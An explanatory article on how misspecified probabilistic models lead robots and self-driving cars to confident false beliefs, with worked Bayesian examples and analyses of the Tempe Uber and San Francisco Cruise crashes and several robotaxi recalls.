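# Robustness of learned or inferred beliefs under model misspecification in safety-critical decision making

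## What is a misspecified model, and what counts as a hidden cause?

In statistics, a model is misspecified when none of the distributions it can represent matches the process that produces the data. This matters for safety when a machine acts on what it infers, as do robots that share a room with people, self-driving cars, and the controllers of heavy trucks. Such machines can seldom directly measure what matters most to their decisions. A car's sensors detect a pedestrian's position but not where the pedestrian means to go, and a dozen corridors in an office building may look the same to a robot's camera. The machine therefore infers the state of the world from its sensor readings, using a model of how the world produces them. If that model omits something that affects the readings, the machine can calculate correctly and still reach a false conclusion, and more data can increase its confidence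 in that conclusion.

### From sensor reading to belief

Engineers call this account of the world a generative model. The Cornell lecture notes *ECE4960 Fast Robots* divide it into two parts. One gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the robot's action. The other gives the probability of each sensor reading, given the state. The state is whatever the designer chooses to describe, such as the robot's position, whether a door is open, or where a person is heading. It is hidden if the sensors give only indirect or unreliable signs of it. The robot then has to rely on a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible state.

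Bayes' rule updates the belief when a reading arrives. For each state, it multiplies the prior (the belief before the reading) by the likelihood (the probability the model assigns to that reading in that state). It then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to one, which gives the posterior, the belief after the reading. A Bayesian filter repeats this at every time step, first adjusting the belief for how the state may have changed since the previous step.

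An exercise in *Class Meeting 03*, from a University of Chicago robotics course, works through the cycle with numbers. A robot faces a door that may be open or closed, and assigns each a starting probability of 0.5. Its unreliable camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. In the first time step, the robot does nothing and the camera reports "open".

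- Predict: doing nothing leaves the door as it was, so the prediction is again 0.5 and 0.5.
- Correct: for "open", 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30; for "closed", 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.40, gives a posterior of 0.75 for open and 0.25 for closed.

In the second step the robot pushes the door. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open one open, so this time the prediction changes the belief that the door is open, from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.95. Another "open" report then gives weights of 0.57 for open and 0.01 for closed, which normalize to a belief of about 0.98 that the door is open. The rise from even odds to near certainty is justified because the exercise supplies a correct model of the camera and the arm.

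The prediction step is easy to forget. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), which proposes attaching such a filter to a language model, reports that an earlier version of its algorithm omitted the step by accident. Without it, the posterior is wrong whenever the state can change between readings.

### Planning on a belief

The standard formal setting for decisions of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of the possible states, actions and observations, the two sets of probabilities that make up the generative model, and a reward for each action in each state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the framework from operations research to artificial intelligence. It split the decision-maker into a state estimator, which runs the filter, and a policy,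 which is a rule for choosing actions based only on the estimator's belief.

Basing the policy on the belief saves a great deal of work. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the policy had to depend on the whole record of past actions and observations, the number of possible policies would grow exponentially with the planning horizon. The belief compresses that record into a sufficient statistic, which means that, given the current belief, no further detail of the past would improve the choice of action.

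Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate how the belief is updated using four squares in a row from west to east. The third is a goal that the robot can recognise, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each plain square. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west, and does not observe the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not observe the goal, these probabilities are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in the fourth square.

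Now suppose that the wheels have jammed and the robot has been standing in the westernmost square all along. The model has no state for jammed wheels, so the same observations produce the same belief, with 0.74 on the wrong end of the row. The sufficiency of the belief depends on the planner having "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which Kaelbling and colleagues assume in their statement of the problem. Without such a model, the policy can't detect the error any better than the estimator can, because the belief is its only input.

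A safety margin computed from the belief has the same weakness. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a small drone around a walking person. Their planner accepted a flight path only if the predicted probability of a collision stayed below 1 percent. They point out that any such guarantee depends on the model it is based on.

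### When no setting of the model fits

The review article *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) formally defines misspecification. Here θ denotes everything adjustable in the model, and p(y; θ) is the probability that the model gives to data y under a particular setting. The model is correctly specified if some setting θ* reproduces the true distribution of the data, and misspecified if no setting does. According to Shalizi (2026), in *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, there are very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well specified. Misspecification is therefore normal, and the practical issue is how far the model is from the true distribution and whether the decision depends on that gap.

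The usual measure of the gap is the KL divergence, for which the entry *Kullback Leibler information* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics refers to a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler. For a true distribution p and a model's distribution q over the same possible observations, it is

KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The Kullback-Leibler distance is the log-probability of an observation under the truth minus its log-probability under the model, averaged over observations as they really occur. It measures how much log-probability the model loses per observation by being wrong. The reference page *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* describes it as the extra message length per item when a code relies on the wrong distribution. It is never negative, is zero for a perfect match, and generally changes if p and q are swapped.

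For example, when the door is open, the door camera reports "open" 60 percent of the time, while the hypothesis "closed" predicts 20 percent. The divergence for "closed" is 0.6 log₂ 3 + 0.4 log₂ ½, or about 0.55 bits per reading, and the divergence for "open" is zero. In a misspecified model, every setting has a divergence above zero. As data accumulate, the posterior generally settles on the setting with the smallest divergence, which may still be badly wrong about what matters for safety.

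Sensor noise and unknown parameter values look like misspecification but are much less troublesome. The camera misses an open door four times in ten, but the model includes that error rate, so the filter discounts each reading accordingly. *Recursive Least Squares with Forgetting for Online Estimation of Vehicle Mass*, by Vahidi, Stefanopoulou and Peng, reports that a heavy truck's mass can vary by as much as 400 percent with its load. A model that includes mass as a parameter can still estimate it from engine torque and acceleration. The paper's method came within 5 percent of the true mass when the driving was varied enough to be informative.

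A bad prior also does limited harm. Suppose the door is open, but the door robot starts with a probability of 0.1 for "open" instead of 0.5. Each "open" report multiplies the odds by three (0.6 divided by 0.2) and each "closed" report halves them, so over a long run of reports the odds rise and the effect of the bad prior fades. Jewson likewise notes that the prior's influence shrinks as the sample grows, whereas more data generally cannot cure misspecification. The exception is a prior of exactly zero, which stays zero whatever the robot observes. Ruling a possibility out in the prior therefore has the same effect as leaving it out of the model.

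### What a model can leave out

A hidden cause is something unobserved that affects the observations or the results of actions. Whether the door is open is a hidden cause of the camera's reports, and the filter can handle it because the model represents it. Hidden causes become a problem when the model doesn't represent them, which can happen in several ways.

A model can be misspecified because it leaves out a state variable, such as the slope of a road. Vahidi and colleagues write the combined force of slope and rolling resistance on a truck as Mg(μ cos β + sin β), where M is the mass, g is gravity, μ is the coefficient of rolling resistance and β is the angle of the slope. The slope has a major effect on a heavy vehicle and is normally unknown. A controller that assumes a flat road in effect fixes β at zero. For the test truck in their study, μ was about 0.006, while the sine of a one-degree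 slope is about 0.017, so even that slope adds a force nearly three times the rolling resistance. In a flat-road model, the extra force can only appear as an error in something the model does contain, such as the load. Vahidi and colleagues instead estimated the slope alongside the mass, which made it an ordinary uncertain parameter rather than an omission.

A model has a **missing hypothesis** when it includes the right variable but leaves out the variable's true value. For example, a robot's list of destinations for a person crossing a lobby may include only the exits when the person is heading for the vending machine. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household example in which a person pushes a robot arm down because cups should stay close to the table, but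 the robot's model does not include distance from the table as something a person might care about. Bobu and colleagues argue that keeping careful probabilities over the listed hypotheses does not help, because the calculation only compares them with each other and never tests whether any of them is right. It divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to one however badly every hypothesis predicted the data.

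**A missing causal link.** A model can also describe each quantity correctly on its own but get the connections between them wrong. Suppose low sun causes glare on the door robot's lens for several minutes. The model may still have the camera's average error rates exactly right. But a Bayesian filter assumes that successive readings are independent once the state is given, as *ECE4960 Fast Robots* states explicitly. Each "open" report therefore triples the odds, and two of them raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.9. If the glare makes the second report merely repeat the first, the filter has counted the same evidence twice, and the belief should be 0.75.

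These omissions are not sharply distinct. For instance, a designer could supply the missing link by adding glare to the model as a state variable. Under Jewson's definition, all of these omissions are the same condition.

Leaving something out of a model is not always a mistake. The lecture notes *Motion models*, also from Cornell, list environmental changes missing from the state as a typical violation of a filter's assumptions. But they add that an incomplete state is often preferable because it requires less computation, and that filters have proved surprisingly robust in practice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that infer people's preferences from their choices. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared every packet infers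 a taste for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. At the extreme, this kind of error pushes the robot towards the opposite of what the person wants. However, the paper also proves that some errors about the available options neither help nor hurt on average.

### Two doors and a spill

In one example from Fisac and colleagues, a person changes course to avoid coffee spilt on the floor, but the robot's model contains no spill. In a simplified version, a robot watches a person's steps in a room with two doors so that it can keep out of the way. Its model has a single hidden state, the person's destination, which is either door A or door B. The model also assumes that people walk more or less straight to their destination, with the odd stray step. The person is heading for door A, but the spill lies across the direct path and the robot's sensors do not detect it. The person walks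 round the spill on the side nearer door B.

The robot may misjudge where a foot lands, but the model can allow for this sensor noise. How straight people usually walk is a parameter, which the robot could estimate by watching more of them. Its prior may favour one door too strongly, but further steps would normally correct that. The model cannot account for the spill, however, because its list has no entry for "going to door A, round an obstacle". It can treat a sidestep only as a stray step by someone going to door A or a purposeful step by someone going to door B, so the belief shifts towards door B while the detour lasts. The planner relies only on this belief, so it treats the floor in front of door A as free and sends the robot across it just as the person clears the spill and turns back towards door A.

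## What has happened when self-driving cars planned on an incomplete model?

In the spill example, the robot crosses a room at the wrong moment because its model cannot represent what made a person step aside. Two self-driving cars have hit pedestrians after similar errors. One killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The other ran over a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 and then dragged her along the road. In both cases, investigators obtained enough recorded data to reconstruct what the software was predicting, often to within a tenth of a second.

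### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying a test version of Uber's automated driving system was heading north on Mill Avenue at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was walking across the road from the car's left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out how the software handled her. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.)

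The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history (the places where the software had already detected it) and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

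Two rules mattered a great deal. The software assigned no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated the object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. A Bayesian filter would have kept the earlier positions, because they are evidence of how an object is moving, whatever its class.

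The record of the last six seconds shows both rules at work.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
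| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The cause missing from the model was a person crossing the road on foot. Even the last prediction was of a bicycle in the car's lane. Her changing position was evidence against these predictions. An object that is static in one place at 5.2 seconds and in another at 2.6 seconds must have moved, but the software could not compare the two positions because it treated the object as new after each change of class.

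The system made a series of wrong predictions rather than growing steadily more certain of one falsehood, and evidence had little chance to accumulate. But the lost history does not fully explain the errors. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds the class stayed at "bicycle", and the record lists no change in the predicted path. For that full second, the software had a continuous track of something moving sideways and still predicted that it would follow the left lane. It seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the class than to the observed motion.

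According to the NTSB, the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no explicit goal, but it might still predict from their observed velocity that they would cross, if it continually detected them and classed them as pedestrians. A common summary of the crash leaves this out and says that the software had no way to represent such pedestrians. The NTSB encouraged that reading by writing that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software never classed this woman as a pedestrian, so adding a jaywalking goal to that class would not have helped on its own. The NTSB attributes the failure to the combination of the wrong classes, the discarded history and the lack of a jaywalking goal.

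At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software treated the pedestrian as a static object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and give the operator a chance to intervene. Uber told investigators it had worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could not prevent a collision after that second, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit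 her at 39 mph.

Calculations from the recorded speeds show that the wrong predictions left the car too little room to stop. At 2.6 seconds before impact, it was about 50 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's own braking limits, ignoring any delay in the brakes. At 1.2 seconds, it had about 22 metres left, which was too little even if it had immediately braked as hard as those limits allowed.

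The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. The bad prediction led to a death because no working safeguard could stop the car independently of it.

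### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, which later commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines that analysis with a law firm's companion report into a single timeline, counted from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

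The robotaxi and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman then began to cross against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane because it correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it reached her.

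At 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but according to Exponent, the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, at 21.7 mph and in full view of the robotaxi's camera.

Cruise points out that up to then the software had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But it lacked the causal link between them, that a car can strike a person and change where that person goes next. The planner therefore had no basis for slowing down. The robotaxi held its speed for about a second after the Nissan hit her, and then gently accelerated.

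The software lost track of her two seconds before impact and recognised her only intermittently after that. She entered the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision, but the software commanded braking and steering only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object occupying the road. The robotaxi was travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her.

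In a second error, the collision detector then registered a side impact, although the front bumper had struck the pedestrian first. This was partly because the car's own body hid much of her from the lidar at that range. Cruise explains that the side-impact reading led the car to pull over out of traffic, when it should have made an emergency stop. An error in the map also contributed, since the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, began to move again about 0.05 seconds later, and dragged her for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

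The missing cause this time was a person under the car, and several signals pointed to it:

- The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.
- The software had been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away until moments before, and she had not reappeared anywhere else.
- At 3.8 seconds the left front wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the car was moving, because her body was holding the car back.

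The wheel spin ended the episode. At 5.8 seconds it put the software into a degraded mode that gradually slowed the car. The car stopped for good at 8.8 seconds, about seven seconds after it had begun to move again. Otherwise the pullover might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software had detected that the car was not moving as it should, using a check that crudely resembles the statistical tests engineers run on prediction errors, but it never identified the reason.

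This accident is closer than the one in Tempe to a case of fixed false belief. In Tempe the predictions kept changing, but here one wrong diagnosis lasted for the whole manoeuvre despite contrary evidence from the camera and the wheels. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see what had happened, but the car was already pulling over, so they had no time to correct the diagnosis. Koopman argues that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves, whatever the pressure to clear the road.

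Some Cruise employees thought it unreasonable to expect the software to follow a person through an event like this, and the law firm recorded the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman argues that a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane was a warning in itself, as was a car hitting her, so the software did not need to foresee her exact trajectory. Exponent partly agreed. It listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor, and it acknowledged that an attentive human driver would not have driven on after the impact without investigating.

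Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the robotaxi, and Uber's system had also reported no faults on its last trip. Ordinary fault-finding would have passed both cars, because the failure was in the model of the world their components relied on.

### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Companies that operate robotaxis in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports are short, but several recent ones describe a cause related to the car's beliefs.

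In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, the robotaxi company Zoox describes cars that creep out of a driveway at right angles to a robotaxi's path and then stop. A robotaxi traveling at over 40 mph might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what such a car would do and be unable to avoid a crash. The recall covered 270 units, and NHTSA says Zoox had updated all the affected driverless vehicles on public roads by 17 April 2025.

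In other cases, the software lost information it once had. Zoox reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that a stationary or very slow robotaxi might set off after it had stopped detecting a person lying right beside it, a situation similar to the San Francisco case. In May 2026, a Waymo robotaxi correctly recognised a police officer's signal to stop at a junction, and stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car drove on without permission and collided with another vehicle. According to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not adequately retain the officer's instruction, which was still in force, while the officer was out of sight.

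US drivers must wait while a stopped school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's cars also had instructions to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an August 2025 software release changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Some cars that had been waiting correctly for a bus then inferred that they were obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

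The main remedy Waymo describes changed how the car acted on its prediction, not the prediction itself, so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. That is a sensible precaution when a belief may be wrong, but it does not seem to have solved the problem. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the remedy was in place, so the cause given in 2025 was probably only part of the explanation.

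Waymo's construction-zone recall is weaker evidence. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 events in April and May 2026 in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. It attributes them to the cars failing to recognise the zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first cause is an error of belief, since the second can lead a car into a lane it has correctly identified as closed. Waymo does not divide the 13 events between the two causes. Tiền Phong counts 11 further entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, after the software update.

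### What accident reports can and cannot show

These documents show that the failure happens outside the laboratory, and sometimes exactly how, but not how often. Investigators and regulators learn of a wrong belief mainly when a car hits something or breaks a traffic law, and harmless wrong beliefs seldom appear in public records. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. Nobody has published how often the software predicted those crossings correctly.

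Controlled comparisons are also missing, although two attempts came fairly close. Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through its software of September 2018, which kept an object's tracking history when its class changed. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the new version would have classed the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. The replay shows that better software could have coped, but not which change was responsible, because the new version contained other changes and keeping the history does not by itself explain why the classification improved. Volvo simulated its own braking system in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the car's sensors worked ideally. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

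CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes the closest thing to a repeated trial. A tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, and a Waymo car hit the pickup after wrongly predicting how it would move. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car made the same error and hit the same pickup. A gap in a model that both cars share would explain the repeated error better than random sensor noise would.

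Hindsight is a harder problem, because every model leaves out countless things, and after a crash it is easy to pick one and blame the crash on its omission. This objection is weakest for Tempe, where Uber's own operator training covered jaywalkers, so the company already knew of the hazard. It is stronger for San Francisco, where the sequence of events was unusual, though Koopman's point about the earlier warning signs does not depend on foreseeing that sequence. The companies also supply much of the evidence about themselves. Exponent worked for Cruise, parts of its analysis remain redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the analysis presents Cruise in the best possible light.

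None of these documents gives the probabilities behind the predictions. Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, but the NTSB's table lists only one outcome at each moment. Zoox calls a prediction "confident" without giving a number. The records can show that a car acted on a false belief while contrary evidence was coming in, but not whether that evidence raised or lowered the software's confidence in the belief.

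## Why does more evidence make a wrong belief more confident?

The crash records don't include the probabilities behind the software's predictions, but similar probabilities can be calculated by hand for a small example. In the earlier room with two doors, door A is on the left and door B is on the right. Under the robot's model, each step has a 0.8 probability of going left if the person is heading for A, and 0.2 if they are heading for B. The person is actually heading for neither door. They are pacing during a phone call, and 60 percent of their steps happen to go left.

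Suppose the robot starts with even odds and watches 50 steps, 30 to the left and 20 to the right. Each left step multiplies the odds that the person is walking to door A by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), and each right step divides them by 4. The 20 right steps cancel 20 of the left steps, and the other 10 left steps raise the odds to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 to 1. If the person keeps pacing this way for another 50 steps, the odds pass a trillion to one.

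### Why the odds keep growing

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. For any two hypotheses A and B, and observations y₁ to yₙ that the model treats as independent,

log(odds after n observations) = log(prior odds) + Σᵢ log[p_A(yᵢ) / p_B(yᵢ)]

Each observation adds one term to the sum. To find the average size of a term, weight each possible observation by its true probability p(y), then multiply and divide by p(y) inside the logarithm:

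Σ p(y) log[p_A(y) / p_B(y)]
= Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p_B(y)] − Σ p(y) log[p(y) / p_A(y)]
= KL(p, p_B) − KL(p, p_A)

With each observation, the log-odds for A grow on average by B's divergence from the truth minus A's. If the observations are independent draws from p, the law of large numbers keeps their total growth after n observations close to n times that difference, so the odds grow exponentially. Because the growth depends only on the difference, two very inaccurate hypotheses produce the same growth as a perfect one and a slightly flawed one if their divergences differ by the same amount.

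For the person on the phone, in natural logarithms (divide by 0.693 for bits), the divergences per step are:

- for A, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105
- for B, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382

The difference is 0.277 per step, or 13.86 over 50 steps. Raising e to that power gives about 1.05 million, which matches the count of steps.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use the same three frequencies in an example about coin tosses. They point out that a wrong model makes the belief slower to settle. If the person were walking to A, the log-odds would grow by 0.832 per step, three times as fast as when the person paces, and after 50 steps the chance that B is ahead would be about one in two million. With the person pacing, that chance is about 6 percent, and the belief still becomes certain after more steps.

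The paper also considers a true frequency of exactly one half. Both hypotheses are then equally far from the truth, and the log-odds have zero average growth. The robot still usually becomes confident in one of them, because every step multiplies or divides the odds by 4 and the log-odds drift at random. After 100 steps, there is a 37 percent chance that the odds are at least a million to one in favour of one door.

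### What the theorems require

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the parameter settings with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. There can be more than one such setting, and Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. The robot that drifts between two equally bad doors behaves in much the same way. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is true.

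Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, describe the shape of the posterior as well as its destination. For independent observations, their conditions are roughly these:

- A single setting, θ*, has the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, and that divergence is finite.
- Near θ*, the log-likelihood changes smoothly, and the divergence curves upwards in every direction, like the bottom of a bowl.
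- The prior has a continuous, positive density around θ*.
- With enough data, statistical tests can separate θ* from settings a fixed distance away.

As data accumulate, the posterior under a wrong model approaches a normal distribution centred on the setting that fits the data best. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it. The same happens when the model is correct, so the shape of the posterior cannot be used to tell whether the model is wrong.

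These conditions can be hard to meet. For instance, a robot's successive sensor readings are seldom independent draws from one distribution. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows that in large models the posterior also concentrates near the points of smallest divergence among those the prior allows, at a speed that depends on how rich the model is and how much prior probability lies near the best point.

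### Why the width stops measuring the error

People usually read the width of a posterior as a margin of error. This works when the model is correct and the sample is large, because a 95 percent credible interval (a range that holds 95 percent of the posterior probability) then also contains the true value in about 95 percent of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that this agreement fails under misspecification.

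For a single parameter, let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at θ*. When V is large, small changes in the parameter make the predictions much worse. The posterior's variance is approximately 1/(nV). But the best-fitting value varies from one data set to the next, and its real variance is J/(nV²), where J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* varies between observations. With several parameters the formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two variances agree when J equals V, which is guaranteed only if the model is correct. The posterior's width does not depend on J.

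For example, a model might estimate an average and assume that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the posterior is three times too narrow, and the 95 percent interval contains the true average only about 49 percent of the time. If the real noise is smaller than assumed, the interval is too wide.

Leaving out a cause can also make a model overconfident. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulate an outcome that depends on three unrelated inputs plus noise, and fit a model that omits the input with the largest effect. The missing input acts as extra noise, making the actual noise variance twice what the model assumes. The model still finds the right weights for the other two inputs, but the sandwich formula implies that its 95 percent intervals contain those weights only about 83 percent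 of the time.

That is a mild case, because the centre of the posterior is in the right place. Suppose a robot measures its distance from a wall 2 metres away. Its model assumes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, but one reading in a hundred misses the wall and comes back as the sensor's maximum range, 60 metres. The KL-closest distance under this model is the average reading, 2.58 metres. After 1,000 readings, the robot's 95 percent interval extends about 3 millimetres either side of its estimate. But from one run to the next, the estimate varies by about 36 centimetres either side of 2.58 metres, which is itself 58 centimetres too long. The sandwich formula would correct the interval's width but not its centre, and more readings would only bring the estimate closer to 2.58 metres.

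Jewson traces this sensitivity to the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each observation. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a few observations that are nearly impossible under the model can outweigh many ordinary ones.

### Certainty is a comparison between hypotheses

Entropy measures how undecided a belief is, in bits. The entropy of the robot watching the two doors falls from 1 bit to about 0.00002 bits after the 50 steps. The robot with the unreliable door camera had a correct model and reached a belief of 0.98 that its door was open, which leaves about 0.13 bits. Judging safety by entropy would therefore favor the first robot, whose belief is wrong, because its entropy is thousands of times lower.

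This matters for planners that gather more information when they are uncertain and act when they are not, because at odds of a million to one they would act without looking again. The excess certainty also takes time to undo. If the caller hangs up and walks to door B, with four steps in five going right, the robot needs about 17 more steps to return to even odds. A filter that allowed for people changing their destination would recover sooner, since it would gradually discount the old steps.

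The steps the robot observed fit both of its hypotheses badly. Someone walking to door A would take about 40 left steps in 50, and the model gives only about a one in 1,000 chance of 30 or fewer. Under hypothesis B, the chance of 30 or more is below one in a billion. The robot is therefore almost certain of A, even though the steps it observed were very unlikely under A. Bayes' rule only compares the two hypotheses, and dividing by the total probability of the data removes the information about how badly both fit. Checking whether that total is unusually small is a separate test, which somebody has to add.

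As data accumulate, the robot becomes more confident in A even though A fits the data worse. After 500 steps, 300 of them left, the odds for A are about 10⁶⁰ to 1, yet if A were true, the chance of so few left steps would be below 1 in 10²². The divergence of 0.105 determines how fast the fit worsens, and the difference of 0.277 determines how fast confidence grows. Because both are positive, both trends continue with more data.

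### When the belief does not even reach the best model

So far, the belief has at least ended up at the least bad hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) show that getting there can take a very long time, even in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and the standard version assumes that the noise is the same size everywhere.

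Their experiment used Bayes' rule to choose among models with 0 to 50 inputs. Only the first four inputs affected the output, each with a weight of 0.1. In the control condition, the standard model was correct, and the noise variance was 1/40. In the other condition, a coin toss decided whether each data point was an ordinary one with a noise variance of 1/20 or one where every input and the output were exactly zero. The average noise variance was therefore the same as in the control, and the model was wrong only in assuming constant noise. Because the zero points, unlike outliers, lay exactly on the correct regression line, one would expect them to be harmless.

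Over 30 runs, Bayesian inference did very well in the control condition, and raising the maximum from 50 inputs to 100 made practically no difference. With the zero points included, the posterior moved to models with more and more inputs as the data came in. It also became overconfident, with prediction errors larger than it implied. In the 2014 version, Grünwald and van Ommen report a squared error about three times the best achievable until about 100 data points. The posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 available inputs than with 50. They conclude that with an unlimited number of inputs it would probably never recover. They have not proved this for regression, though Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar failure in a more artificial classification problem.

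In the two-door example, a belief of two thirds in A and one third in B would predict a left step with probability (2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6, which is the true probability. A mixture of false hypotheses can therefore predict better than any one of them. With only two doors, the posterior soon concentrates on one, because the model assumes that a single destination explains every step. With many regression models to combine, the posterior can stay mixed for much longer. No single model in the experiment could have less noise at zero than elsewhere, but a mixture of complicated models could, and up to about 100 data points it assigned the data a higher probability than the best single model did. However, the models in the mixture described the real relationship between inputs and output poorly.

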